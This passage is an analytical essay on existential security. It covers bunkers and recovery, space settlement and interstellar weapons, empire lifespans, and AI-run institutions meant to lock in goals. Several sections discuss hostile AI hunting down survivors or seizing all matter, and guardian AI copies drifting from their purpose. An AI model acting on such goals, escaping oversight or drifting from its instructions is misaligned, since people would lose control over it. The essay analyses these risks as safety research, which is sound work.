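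His argument against refuges as a general remedy is strong. But submarines surface after a few months, and uncontacted peoples might not rebuild an industrial civilization, as he acknowledges. Biologists have since identified a danger that fits neither of his categories well. Mirror bacteria, if someone made them, might reach even isolated peoples through soil and water. To survive that, a refuge's residents would need to be able to live without anything from the Earth's surface, which *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) calls surface independence. Even then, they could leave safely only if they found a defense or the bacteria died out.

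### Could survivors rebuild?

Jebari assumes that humanity needs at least 80 people to survive, based on a genetic study of the first Americans. That study estimated the number of effective breeders, so the actual group was probably larger. By a standard formula, 80 effective breeders would keep about 94% of their genetic diversity over ten generations. Inbreeding would therefore be a smaller threat to such a group than a failed harvest or an epidemic.

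Recovery from 100 survivors would be slow. If their number grew by 1% a year, it would reach a billion after about 1,600 years. At 0.1% a year, which is faster than the long-run average before industrialization, it would take about 16,000 years. But a disaster that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million people, roughly the world's population in 1000 BCE, along with tools, roads and buildings.

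The economist Robin Hanson suggested filling a refuge with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, since 100 people can't run an industrial economy. Beckstead replies that many people with those skills would survive elsewhere. He thinks a refuge might be most useful for keeping skilled people, food and equipment together while other survivors struggled to organize.

Seed stores have already proved useful. After war cut off a major seed bank near Aleppo in Syria, its scientists withdrew samples from the vault at Svalbard in 2015 and regrew the collection in Lebanon and Morocco. Knowledge is harder to restore from storage because much expertise is never written down. When the United States needed more of a secret warhead material called Fogbank in the 2000s, it had kept few records and most of the experts had left. Relearning how to make it took years and cost $69 million, even with a working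 industry and a large budget.

Survivors would also find fewer easily extracted resources, though this would probably slow recovery more than prevent it. Jebari worries that people have already used up the coal and oil that a society with little equipment could extract, so he would stock refuges with solar cells and machines for making tools. But large deposits of coal remain near the surface, and charcoal can replace coal in making iron, as it still does in parts of Brazil. Ruined cities would contain huge amounts of refined metal, and recycling aluminum takes only about 5% of the energy needed to make it from ore.

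Culture might be a greater obstacle. Beckstead cites the historian Joel Mokyr, who argues that industrial technology depended on particular European habits of science and might otherwise never have appeared. Survivors would already know that such technology is possible. The historical evidence comes only from regional collapses, in which neighbors could help. Greeks lost writing after about 1200 BCE and regained it some four centuries later by adapting the Phoenician alphabet. After a global collapse, an intact Australia could help other regions recover far better than a bunker with 150 people could.

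### What AI would add

An AI model can answer questions and adapt instructions to the materials at hand, which a library can't do. A capable model also fits on a portable drive. If robots could mine, build and repair without much human help, even a small group might restart industry without waiting centuries for its population to grow.

To replace their own computers, survivors would need factories able to make all their own parts, and nobody has built one. Advanced chips come from a supply chain that spans the world, so survivors would depend on old hardware. If half the remaining computers failed every five years, a store of 1,000 would be down to about one after 50 years. Survivors would therefore have to learn what they needed from the machines within two generations.

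Relying on AI before a disaster could make recovery harder. People who leave farming, medicine and engineering to machines may lose the skills they would need if the machines stopped. If an AI system had caused the catastrophe, survivors might also be unable to trust a stored copy of it. Printed manuals and people who regularly practice essential skills are a safer backup, though less capable.

### Survivors whom someone is looking for

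Refuges work best against dangers that don't react to them, such as a virus or a darkened sky. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "agency risk" for a deliberate attempt by people or machines to reach everyone, and note that such an attacker can anticipate survivors' plans. A sealed bunker's reactor would give off heat, and the bunker's location would probably appear in somebody's records. Settlements beyond Earth would be harder to reach, but an attacker might still get to them. A refuge might help if a hostile AI system released a pathogen and then stopped working, but it would be useless against a capable system that kept searching.

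Refuges also cannot help against permanent tyranny. The population would still be alive, so there would be no need to repopulate, and 150 people in a bunker could not overthrow a world government. The regime might even take over the refuges to protect itself.

### Would refuges make leaders reckless?

Leaders who believe humanity has a backup might take greater risks. If refuges halved the chance that a global catastrophe caused extinction, such catastrophes would have to become twice as common to cancel the benefit. But if refuges reduced that chance by only 5%, which is closer to Beckstead's view of their value, catastrophes would have to become just over 5% more common. Every additional catastrophe would also kill enormous numbers of people, even if humanity survived.

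Studies of car safety offer a loose comparison. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers responded to mandatory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, enough to offset the lives saved. A 2003 study of American seat-belt laws by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that belts reduced deaths, with no significant sign of riskier driving. But a seat belt protects the driver who takes the risk, while a refuge for strangers does not protect the leader who starts a war. Leaders already have their own bunkers, so Jebari's refuges would barely change their personal risk, especially if the lottery excluded officials and their families.

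Shelters for a whole population are more worrying because a rival could see them, like a missile shield, as preparation for a first strike. Recklessness is also a greater concern with AI, since a developer might treat refuges as insurance against losing control of a system, which is the danger they protect against least.

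## Would spreading into space make civilization safer?

A large enough disaster can reach every refuge on Earth. Carl Sagan concluded that any civilization must become spacefaring to survive. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, whom *High risk, low reward* cites, argues that settling space is the only realistic way for humanity to survive in the long term. They reason that distance offers protection, since a nuclear winter on Earth would not darken the sky over Mars.

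Suppose ten settlements each face an independent 10% risk of destruction per century. The chance of losing all ten in the same century is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If there is also a 1% chance per century of a disaster that destroys every settlement together, the total risk of losing all ten rises to about 1%, practically all of it from the shared disaster.

Dispersal still helps a great deal, but most of the benefit comes from the second settlement. A single planet exposed to both dangers would face a risk of 10.9%. Two settlements reduce the risk to 2% and three to 1.1%, and adding more makes almost no difference.

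The surviving settlements also have to replace the ones that are lost. A group of ten would lose about one settlement per century. If nobody refounded them, there would be a 95% chance that all ten were gone after 5,000 years, even without the shared danger.

### Which dangers does distance block?

| Danger | Would settlements elsewhere in the solar system escape? | Would settlements around other stars escape? |
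|---|---|---|
| Asteroid, supervolcano, nuclear winter | Yes, if they can live without Earth | Yes |
| Engineered pandemic | Only if they quarantine arrivals | Probably, because voyages last years |
| Solar superflare or nearby exploding star | Not reliably | Yes, if they are far enough apart |
| Hostile AI | Probably not | Only if they keep out its signals and machines |
| Self-replicating probes | Only if they can destroy the probes | Only if they can destroy the probes |
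| Vacuum decay | No | No |

Self-replicating probes are machines that travel to a new place, build copies of themselves from local materials and send the copies onward. They could be used for harmless exploration, but someone could also program them to destroy every civilization they found. Distance would delay them but not weaken them, because they could rebuild their numbers at each stop.

Vacuum decay, which physicists have considered as a possible accident, would create a bubble of altered space that expands at the speed of light and eventually overtakes any settlement in the galaxy. Settlers who reached sufficiently distant galaxies in time would be isolated from it, because the expansion of the universe is carrying those galaxies away so fast that light leaving here now will never reach them. A reader replying to *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* suggests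 this, but also claims that probes flying apart at nearly the speed of light would be out of each other's reach. Their speed alone would not isolate them, because light eventually catches anything slower.

### Too late, or too little?

Thorstad accepts in *High risk, low reward* that settling space would protect humanity from natural disasters. But Ord, whose estimates he uses, puts the natural risk over the next century at one in ten thousand and the total risk at one in six. Removing all of the natural risk would lower the total by less than a thousandth. Settlement might help with climate change too, but Ord puts that risk at only one in a thousand.

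Most of the total risk comes from engineered pathogens and misaligned AI, and Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could defeat an AI that had conquered Earth. Settlements light years apart might have years to prepare for such a threat, but he doesn't expect them to exist for many millennia, which would be too late to make the time of perils short.

Physics allows a much faster schedule. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does, including intelligence and self-replication, and to automate any task. Their plan begins with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine the planet, lift the material into orbit and turn it into more solar collectors, which beam energy back for more mining. Each batch takes five years to process, but growth is exponential, so the machines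 take Mercury apart in just over 31 years.

The collectors would then surround the Sun. With six hours of the Sun's output, fixed launchers could send two fusion-powered probes to each of about 760 million galaxies. That calculation assumes a payload of 30 grams, containing an AI system and the tools to build everything else. With a 500-ton payload, the cautious upper limit that Armstrong and Sandberg take from a 1980 design, the launches would take 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg are showing what is possible, and they expect the necessary technologies only sometime in the next few millennia.

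If the AI transition brings full automation sooner, Thorstad's "many millennia" could shrink to decades. A probe traveling at half the speed of light would reach the nearest star in under nine years. But the arrival of a 30-gram probe would not establish a society, and someone would still have to decide who or what should live there. The order of events also supports Thorstad. Rapid settlement would depend on automation produced by the AI transition, so settlements around other stars could not protect anyone during the transition.

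Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, replies that settlement doesn't need to protect everyone. An AI system can spread by radio only if somebody receives the signal. Some settlers would leave Earth to get away from its culture, or specifically to preserve humanity, and might refuse all contact. If there were many settlements, a small minority that isolated themselves would be enough for humanity to have a long future. He thinks even ten settlements within the solar system would offer a reasonable chance that some cut themselves off effectively.

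A commenter on Rendall's post objected that a hostile AI system could send a killer probe, which would work even against a settlement with no receiver. Present spacecraft can reach Pluto in only about ten years, and settlements there would be much more fragile than cities on Earth. Rendall replied that an attacker would need strange motives to hunt down hermits. The commenter responded that an AI system that wanted all available matter, for example to build computers, would have the same reason to take Pluto as to take the Earth, which seems right.

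Hermits would also have to make everything they need. Rendall suggests that some settlements might survive by giving up modern technology, but nobody could live that way on Mars, where even breathable air requires machinery. His argument is much stronger for other star systems with habitable worlds than for the solar system. Nearer settlements could still serve as refuges because, as another commenter pointed out, a colony only has to outlast a nuclear winter or a pandemic and be able to return to Earth afterward.

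In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall puts the chance of lasting survival at 5 or 10%, partly because of space settlement. This is compatible with most of what Thorstad says, because a small chance of safety in the distant future does not mean the time of perils will be short.

### Neighbors with powerful weapons

Daniel Deudney, who favors mutual restraint between states, argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space would make humanity less safe. Rocket technology made both satellite launches and nuclear missiles possible, and he expects later space technology to be at least as useful for war. He compares a settled solar system to the islands of Polynesia, "with hydrogen bombs", in a passage that Rendall quotes. He thinks energy beams might cross the inner solar system about as quickly as missiles now cross the Earth.

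Asteroid deflection is the clearest case of a protective technology that could become a weapon, since the same push could steer an asteroid toward the Earth. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid called Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. Far more asteroids pass near the Earth than hit it, which would give an attacker many to choose from. Ord worries that the technology would mostly serve mining and military purposes, and so would probably add more danger than it removed.

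He puts the existential risk from asteroids and comets at about one in a million per century. A perfect deflection system would therefore make humanity safer only if the chance of somebody using it to end civilization stayed below that level, which is a demanding standard for any weapon. An asteroid would be a poor weapon for most governments, since it would take years to arrive, everyone could watch it coming, and the impact would harm the attacker too. That last drawback might not deter the apocalyptic residual. Defenders would have an advantage because an attacker must steer the asteroid precisely onto the Earth, while almost any push made early enough would make it miss. The safest policy may be to track asteroids now and build the means to move large ones only when one is on course to hit.

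Weapons between stars would not need asteroids. The energy of a fast object is

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

Any fast starship is also a potential missile. At 90% of the speed of light, a one-tonne object carries about 1.2 × 10^20 joules of kinetic energy. That is equivalent to 28 gigatonnes of TNT, roughly ten times the explosive power of all today's nuclear weapons. A few thousand tonnes at that speed would match the energy of the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The solar collectors that Armstrong and Sandberg describe could supply the energy for the one-tonne object in about two millionths of a second. Their 35-tonne fission probe, travelling at half the speed of light, would hit with the energy of about 116 gigatonnes of TNT if it failed to brake.

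Whether such weapons favor the attacker depends on distance. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that attackers already have the advantage in orbit around the Earth. At the other extreme, Beren Millidge argues in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* that wars between galaxies would rarely be worth fighting. An 80,000 Hours video about his essay estimates that a missile launched from the Andromeda galaxy at 90% of light speed would give its target up to 250,000 years of warning. A laser would give no warning, but the attacker would have to aim using light that left the target 2.5 million years ago, so habitats that kept changing course would be almost impossible to hit.

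Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge's point that invaders must also slow down at the end of the journey and carry the fuel to do it. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, stopping a 30-gram payload from half the speed of light takes about 31 tonnes of fission rocket, roughly a million times the payload's mass. That makes it very hard to send an army, but a self-replicating machine could build one after it arrived.

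Millidge says he is not a physicist, and an unsigned review, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, finds that several steps in his argument fail, although his conclusion may survive. Even if he is right, the first settlements would be much closer together than galaxies. A missile from the nearest star at 90% of light speed would take 4.7 years to arrive, but the light from its launch would take 4.2, leaving less than six months of warning. If defenders saw the launch and immediately fired a laser at the missile, they would have to change its sideways speed by only about one meter per second to make it miss an Earth-sized planet. If they first noticed it one light-hour away, they would have 400 seconds before impact and would have to change its sideways speed by about 30 kilometers per second.

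The philosopher Émile P. Torres argued in 2018 that fear would lead space settlements to war, as Thomas Hobbes thought it did among people without a government. Torres expects settlers in different environments to drift apart in culture, values and eventually biology. Each group would have terrible weapons and know little about the others' intentions, and they would be too far apart for any common authority to keep the peace.

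Rendall replies that distance also removes reasons to fight. Bolivia and Bhutan don't go to war, presumably because they have little to do with each other. He adds that war across space would be difficult and pointless, as it once was between Europe and the Americas. That example helps Torres more than Rendall, because the peace ended when Europeans learned to cross the ocean, with terrible results for the people in the Americas. Rendall's point about motives holds as long as neither side can strike first with impunity. If one could, fear alone might be motive enough to attack, even for settlements with nothing to gain from each other.

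### One fatal act among billions of settlements

Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) argues that settling space makes some disasters more likely. If the inhabitants of a single star system can trigger vacuum decay or release probes that nobody can stop, then every newly settled system adds another opportunity for disaster. Stone's follow-up, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, quotes Ord making the same point. A civilization with 100 billion settled systems would face as much of this danger in one century as a single system would in 100 billion centuries.

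Suppose each system has a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of starting such a disaster. With 100 billion systems, the chance that at least one does is about 10% per century, the same risk that each settlement faced in the first example. To keep the total risk at 1% over a billion years, each system's risk would have to be about one in 10^20 per century, far lower than any institution or machine has demonstrated.

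The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that such a disaster is physically possible, that no defense exists, and that each system's risk never falls. Stone guesses there is a 50% chance that physics permits vacuum decay. In the follow-up, he puts the chance that any danger of this kind is real and could destroy a galactic civilization at between 20% and 70%, "depending on the day". By his own figures, then, his claim that a catastrophe is inevitable has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. One critic, replying to *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, thinks most of the listed disasters either have a defense or rely on shaky physics.

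If the danger is real, somebody has to prevent it in every star system, and the speed of light makes that hard to do from a distance. A signal takes at most about 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so an authority on one could supervise the other. The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, so if settlers there broke a rule, Earth would learn of it 4.2 years later. A police ship that then left immediately at half the speed of light would arrive almost 13 years after the violation. If technology were advancing by a century every decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think possible during the AI transition, the settlers would have made over a century of progress by then. Across the galaxy, the delays would reach tens of thousands of years.

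Enforcement would therefore have to be local and automatic. Stone lists what it would take to prevent every galaxy-ending disaster. The government would have to reach each new place before the settlers or with them, and be impossible to overthrow or evade. It would have to know every route to disaster, observe any activity that might lead to one, and have the power to stop it. It would also need to deal with any alien civilizations. Stone remarks that some of these conditions practically describe God. Outsiders could not correct such a government, since a faction that captured one star system's enforcer would have years before anyone else found out.

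### Waiting, common rules and local defenses

Stone would ban interstellar travel until people have solved these problems. Waiting does little harm if only natural dangers remain, and later ships would probably be fast enough to overtake early ones. But if human-made risk stayed at 0.1% a year, a delay of 1,000 years would probably be fatal. So waiting is a good policy unless a civilization needs distance to become secure.

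A ban would also have to cover everyone able to launch. This seems feasible at first, because the launchers would be enormous and easy to see, but it would get harder as more groups gained access to enough energy to launch. A single departure might be enough to start an expansion that nobody could call back. Stone thinks people could catch up with slow early settlers and persuade them to accept common rules, although he admits that the idea has "bad vibes" and that the settlers might be able to defend themselves.

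Instead of waiting, people could send the rules with the settlers. Every ship might carry the same AI system, built to stop its passengers from doing anything that could destroy the galaxy. This would reduce the number of independent decisions, which causes Stone's problem. But every settlement would then share the system's flaws, and a correction would take years to reach even the nearest star. Some copies might also drift from their original purpose. If one in a million did so each century, that would be 100,000 out of 100 billion, and their neighbors would have to contain them.

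A milder rule would limit how much energy any settlement may control. *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* considers such a limit for disasters that take at least a star's energy output to trigger, enforced by either a stronger power or an alliance of neighbors. Stone worries that an enforcer could become corrupt or cause the disaster itself, and that settlements could secretly pool their resources. The limit would not prevent disasters that need little energy, such as those caused by a small self-replicating machine. Stone also raises the hope that advanced civilizations will converge on similar values, or at least agree not to risk destroying everything. Such agreement would have to be almost universal, because a single exception could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

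Defenses around each star system are the most promising answer to missiles and probes, because they don't require distant settlements to trust each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe one such defense, a cloud of dust. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that hitting a grain of about 1.5 billionths of a gram at 99% of light speed releases as much energy as a grenade. Covering a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit with an average of one grain per square centimeter would take about four trillion tonnes of dust, less than the mass of some asteroids that pass near the Earth. But shielded or heavier missiles would get through, and the dust would drift away and need replacing.

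Several layers of defense would work better, such as distant sensors, lasers, dust, and habitats that can move. Stone now leans toward thinking that defenders have the advantage in interstellar conflict, although in his first post he expected attackers to have it. No layer can stop vacuum decay, and a settlement could still destroy itself. Defenses help dispersal work by making each settlement's fate more independent of the others, but they don't reduce the dangers that all settlements share.

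### Which assumptions decide the matter

The two cases fit into one approximate formula for the risk per century with n settlements:

R(n) ≈ qⁿ + s + nu

Here q is each settlement's own risk, s is a shared risk that doesn't depend on the number of settlements, and u is the chance that any one settlement starts a disaster that destroys them all. Supporters of settlement concentrate on the first term, which shrinks very quickly, Thorstad on the second, and Stone on the third. (The formula holds only while each term is small.)

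If u is zero, adding settlements never increases the risk. If q is 10% and u is one in a million, the risk is lowest with six settlements, and each additional one raises it. Ord has likewise suggested that security rises with expansion for a while and then falls. Whether u can be zero depends largely on physics, because it can't be if some disaster is impossible to defend against. If such a disaster is possible, whether expansion makes civilization safer depends on whether settlements can keep u tiny for billions of years without outside supervision.

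For the next few centuries, the more important question is how soon a settlement could survive without Earth. A few self-sufficient settlements in the solar system would provide nearly all the protection that distance offers against local disasters, and inspectors could still reach them. During this period, settlements would also be most exposed to the weapons Deudney describes, because they would be close enough to attack each other quickly and still too fragile to survive an attack.

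## What does history show about how long political orders last?

Safety that lasts thousands of years needs institutions that last as long, or a reliable way of replacing them. Few states have lasted nearly that long. Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, studied 41 empires from between 3000 BCE and 600 CE and found that their lifetimes fit an exponential distribution. This pattern is expected if an empire's yearly chance of collapse stays constant, so that a 200-year-old empire is as likely to fall in the next year as a 20-year-old one. The fitted rate of 0.46 collapses per century implies an average lifetime of about 220 years, close to the simple average of 215 years from the data reprinted in Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*.

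Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the analysis with 168 empires from the past five thousand years. Their lifetimes again appeared to follow an exponential distribution, with an average of 298 years and a median of 210. The fitted curve matches the longest-lived empires less well. It predicts only about 0.2 empires lasting around 2,000 years in a sample of 168, but two did: Elam in Iran and the Pandyan dynasty in southern India. Two cases with uncertain dates don't refute the model, but they are a reason not to trust it far beyond the data.

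*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) reached a different result using survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. In both the MOROS dataset, with 324 premodern states, and the Seshat dataset, with 291, a state's risk of ending rose over roughly the first two centuries and then leveled off.

Missing records could produce the same pattern. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, notes that a state that collapsed within a few years may have left no trace, or historians may have classed it as an uprising. Seshat also sampled mostly at 100-year intervals, so a short-lived state could fall between two samples. Wand therefore assumed a constant risk of collapse λₛ, and a chance of entering the records that grows with a state's lifetime t:

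observed lifetimes ∝ e^(−λₛt) × (1 − e^(−λₚt))

Here λₚ sets how quickly a state's chance of being in the data grows with how long it lasted. If a state that lasted 50 years had an even chance of being in the data, one that lasted 10 years would have a 13% chance and one that lasted 200 years a 94% chance. Because many short-lived states would be missing, young states would seem safer than they were. This model fits the MOROS data about as well as the rising-risk model does, and the Seshat data slightly less well. It is therefore unsettled whether states really become more fragile in their first two centuries. Lasting security would require the risk to fall with age, but none of these studies found that it does.

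### What counts as an end

The results also depend on when a state counts as having ended. Taagepera (1978), in *Size and Duration of Empires*, whose data Arbesman used, asks whether the Soviet Union was a new empire or tsarist Russia under another name. He measured empires by the land they controlled, and in doubtful cases favored the larger or more durable entity. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, followed the dates that most experts accept, which can mark a total collapse, a change of dynasty or Rome's move from republic to empire. He left out city-states, and also 30 other political entities whose dates or statehood were too unclear. The same places can therefore look very different:

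| Case | Arbesman | Ciliberti | Kemp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elam | 1,000 years | About 2,000 years | Left out |
| Roman Empire | 400 years | Just over 1,000 years | Separate from the Republic |
| Venice | Not in the sample | Just over 1,000 years | Left out |

Kemp also left out the Papal States, so MOROS omits several cases people cite as models of durability. CSER, a Cambridge research center that studies existential risk, describes a stricter version of the dataset that counts a state as ended only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. This version would ignore most palace coups, which matter little to existential security unless they lead to war or tyranny.

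Constitutions usually last much less time than states. The French state, for example, has had more than a dozen constitutions since 1791. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimated that half of national constitutions written since 1789 last no more than about 19 years. Constitutions lasted longer if more groups took part in making them, if they were more detailed and if they were easier to amend. The last finding follows partly from the definition, because the study counts a constitution as ended when a government replaces or suspends it, but not when legislators amend it, however extensively.

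### Lasting ten thousand years

If state lifetimes are exponentially distributed with an average of 220 years, the chance that a state lasts 10,000 years is e^(−10,000/220), or about 2 × 10^−20. With Ciliberti's average of 298 years, it is about 3 × 10^−15, more than 100,000 times higher. Neither number should be taken literally, since the oldest states in the samples lasted only a fifth of the 10,000 years. Still, they show that a single order would have to be a new kind of institution to last that long. For a 90% chance of doing so, its yearly risk of failure could be no more than about 1 in 95,000, some 430 times lower than an empire's.

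The alternative is a succession of orders, each of which keeps the peace and hands over safely to the next. Orders that lasted 220 years on average would need about 45 handovers in 10,000 years. If each handover carried a 1% risk of existential catastrophe, civilization would have a 64% chance of getting through them all. With a 5% risk, the chance would be 10%.

One recent handover went well by this standard, because control of the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons outlasted its government. The breakup in 1991 left nuclear weapons in four of the new countries, and by 1996 three of them had sent theirs to Russia.

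### Four orders that lasted

The Republic of Venice made it very hard for anyone to accumulate power. From 1268 its Great Council chose each doge, the head of state, in ten rounds that alternated between drawing lots and voting. Lots picked thirty councillors and then reduced them to nine, who elected forty others, and so on until a final group of forty-one chose the doge. A family that wanted to fix the result could not know whom to bribe. Other councils watched the doge and limited what he could do alone. These rules protected Venice from its own nobles but not from foreign conquest, and in 1797 the Great Council voted to dissolve itself as Napoleon's army approached. The trade-off for this stability was that membership of the council became largely hereditary after 1297, and most Venetians had no vote.

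The Catholic Church has outlived every state that ruled Europe when it began. Its cardinals elect each new pope, and its doctrine gives him most of his program in advance. This system has broken down at times, as when rival popes claimed the office from 1378 until a church council ended the dispute in 1417. The Church also survived the loss of the Papal States in 1870, because its authority never depended only on territory. Dissenters suffered for the Church's stability, and its errors could take centuries to correct. Church judges condemned Galileo in 1633 for teaching that the Earth moves, and a pope publicly acknowledged the mistake in 1992. The Church also failed to keep the peace in Europe, where Christians fought each other for most of its history.

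Tokugawa Japan kept the peace for more than two centuries. The shoguns made regional lords spend alternate years in Edo, now Tokyo, and leave their wives and heirs there permanently as hostages. The lords also had to pay for two households and long processions between them, which left less money for war. The shoguns also controlled weapons, banned Christianity, restricted foreign trade and forbade most Japanese to leave the country. Isolation kept out ideas that might have unsettled the regime, but also much of the technology it later needed. After American warships arrived in 1853, the shogunate looked weak, and two distant domains armed themselves with Western weapons and led its overthrow in 1868.

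China's history is the closest example of a succession of political orders. *Here today, gone tomorrow?* (Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg) found that emperors' reigns from 221 BCE to 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, with half lasting less than ten years. Dynasties lasted at most about 300 years, according to Washington State University. Yet new rulers kept rebuilding a similar state, with an emperor, appointed officials and a shared education in the Confucian classics. For much of that time, they chose officials by examination. Even the Manchus, who conquered China in the seventeenth century, kept most of this system because they needed it to govern. It ended only when the last dynasty fell in 1912.

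The model survived, but changes of dynasty were often destructive. The wars between the Ming and Qing dynasties may have killed about 25 million people, and China sometimes stayed divided for centuries. Rulers who fought such wars with engineered pathogens might leave nobody to rebuild the administration. A succession of governments can provide existential security only if dangerous weapons stay under control whenever power changes hands.

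These four cases are survivors, so they can't show that their methods generally work. Florence also used lotteries and short terms of office, but the Medici still took control.

### Domination and fragility

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp, who compiled MOROS and is one of Scheffer's co-authors, uses the name "Goliath" for a society built on domination, in which a few people control others' labor and resources. He argues that as inequality grows in such a society, elites extract more from everyone else and compete with each other for power, while corruption spreads and ordinary people lose reasons to defend the system. A drought or an invasion that a healthier society would survive can then bring it down. Kemp also argues that many people were better off after past collapses, because they escaped taxes and forced labor, but that a collapse now would be far more dangerous.

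His account explains why the same shock destroys one state but not another. It is harder to test, because nearly every large premodern state was very unequal, leaving few equal ones for comparison. Venice and Tokugawa Japan were both very hierarchical, yet they lasted longer than most states. Inequality itself may therefore matter less than whether it divides the elite, and both governments took great care to prevent such divisions.

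If Kemp is right, a guardian that held power by domination would undermine itself. But the mechanism he describes depends on people. Hungry peasants revolt, unpaid soldiers desert and ambitious nobles plot. A government that didn't depend on any of them might be both unjust and stable.

### Could AI make an institution permanent?

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that it is technically feasible for an institution to pursue its original goals for at least millions of years. The paper assumes AI systems that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Such an institution could be created if most of the world's economic and military powers used these systems to set it up and make it able to defend itself. The paper does not claim that anyone will do this.

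Their first step is to preserve what an institution's founders meant. Written laws leave out most of what their authors thought, so later readers have to guess how they apply to new situations. An AI system could instead spend a long time learning what the founders meant, and the institution could store the whole system and consult it later. The institution could easily correct small copying errors by keeping several copies and using the majority value of each bit. If each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of corruption between checks, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of eleven is wrong less than once in a billion. This works only if the errors are independent, so the institution would also keep copies in distant places.

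Preserving the goals doesn't guarantee that working AI systems will keep following them. A system has to learn about a changing world, and learning may alter its values. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest restarting an unaltered copy of the original system for important decisions and telling it only what it needs to know. Several copies, briefed in different ways, could debate the question and vote. If value drift were still a concern, an institution could forbid some lines of thought or stop technological progress altogether.

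They consider the arguments about storage and outside threats solid, and are less sure about alignment and drift. They are most confident in millions of years of stability on Earth, because such stability is compatible with complete stagnation. But a permanently stagnant world would not be existentially secure.

Their proposals remove some historical causes of failure much more completely than others:

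| Past cause of failure | Example | With an AI-run institution |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders die and successors disagree | Rival popes after 1378 | Mostly removed |
| Soldiers or officials disobey | Military coups | Removed, if alignment holds |
| Later people reinterpret the rules | Constitutions that courts read in new ways | Reduced, but new situations still require judgment |
| Outsiders conquer the state | Venice in 1797 | Remains, unless the institution dominates the world |
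| New technology upsets the balance | Japan after 1853 | Reduced by dominance, and ends at technological maturity |
| Inequality breeds revolt | Kemp's Goliaths | Resentment remains, but revolt becomes much harder |

Ending aging may do little to prolong dictators' rule. Finnveden and his co-authors cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would rule only four years longer without aging, since most lose power in other ways. Loyal machines would do more to keep an established ruler in power, but they would also make it easier to seize power in the first place.

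If several powers each had their own incorruptible institution, war between them could still end any of them. An institution with no rivals would avoid conquest, but reaching that position is a political achievement that AI may help with but can't guarantee.

Some failures would be new. If every copy of the system shares a flaw, a majority vote among them reproduces it. An attacker who altered the stored original would corrupt every later restart. An institution can also carry out a mistake faithfully. One of Scheffer's co-authors told the University of Exeter that the societies that survived crises "had to reinvent themselves", and an institution built never to change would lose that ability.

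Finnveden and his co-authors propose institutions that could change only through approved processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This is the most promising version of their idea, since AI systems could protect the voting procedure without determining the results. The AI systems would still have to decide what counts as a fair vote in unforeseen circumstances.

The case for permanence is theoretical. The earlier Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"* called its own argument for societies that stay stable for billions of years "pretty hand-wavy" and said no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* fills much of that gap, but its case can't be confirmed by observing an institution for 10,000 years before relying on it.

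An institution meant to last indefinitely may not need to be very reliable at first. Finnveden et al. point out that it could aim to last a few decades, then use that time to make itself last centuries. If its yearly risk of ending started at 1 in 220, the rate for historical empires, and fell steadily by half every 50 years, it would have a 72% chance of lasting indefinitely. People could also find and correct its early mistakes before it became too stable to change. No state in the historical datasets is known to have reduced its risk in this way, so the estimate depends entirely on AI making such a reduction possible.

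## Should existential security come before other goals?

Building institutions that last for centuries would take money, attention and political power that people could use for other ends. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic argument for putting survival first. He compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. Recovery from the first might take centuries, but he thought the second would be many times worse because it would also prevent all future lives. Bostrom later wrote that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for people who want to maximize total well-being. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, quotes this phrase and disputes it.

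Bostrom's conclusion looks strongest when safety preserves the ability to correct other mistakes. A safe civilization can address poverty, injustice and other neglected problems later, but it cannot recover from ruin. Suppose humanity could last a million years. Postponing a reform by a century would remove one ten-thousandth of the time in which people could enjoy it, so the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of ruin by more than 0.01 percentage points. But people who live and die during that century would miss the benefit entirely, and the comparison assumes that the delay ends.

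### If the danger never ends

Thorstad wrote *High risk, low reward* to challenge the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable. He grants his opponents that the best action is the one with the highest expected value, and that future lives count as much as present ones. In his simplest model, which he takes from Ord, every century of human life has the same value v and carries the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then

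V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r

Lowering existential risk from 20% to 0.1% per century raises the value of the future from four centuries like the present one to almost a thousand.

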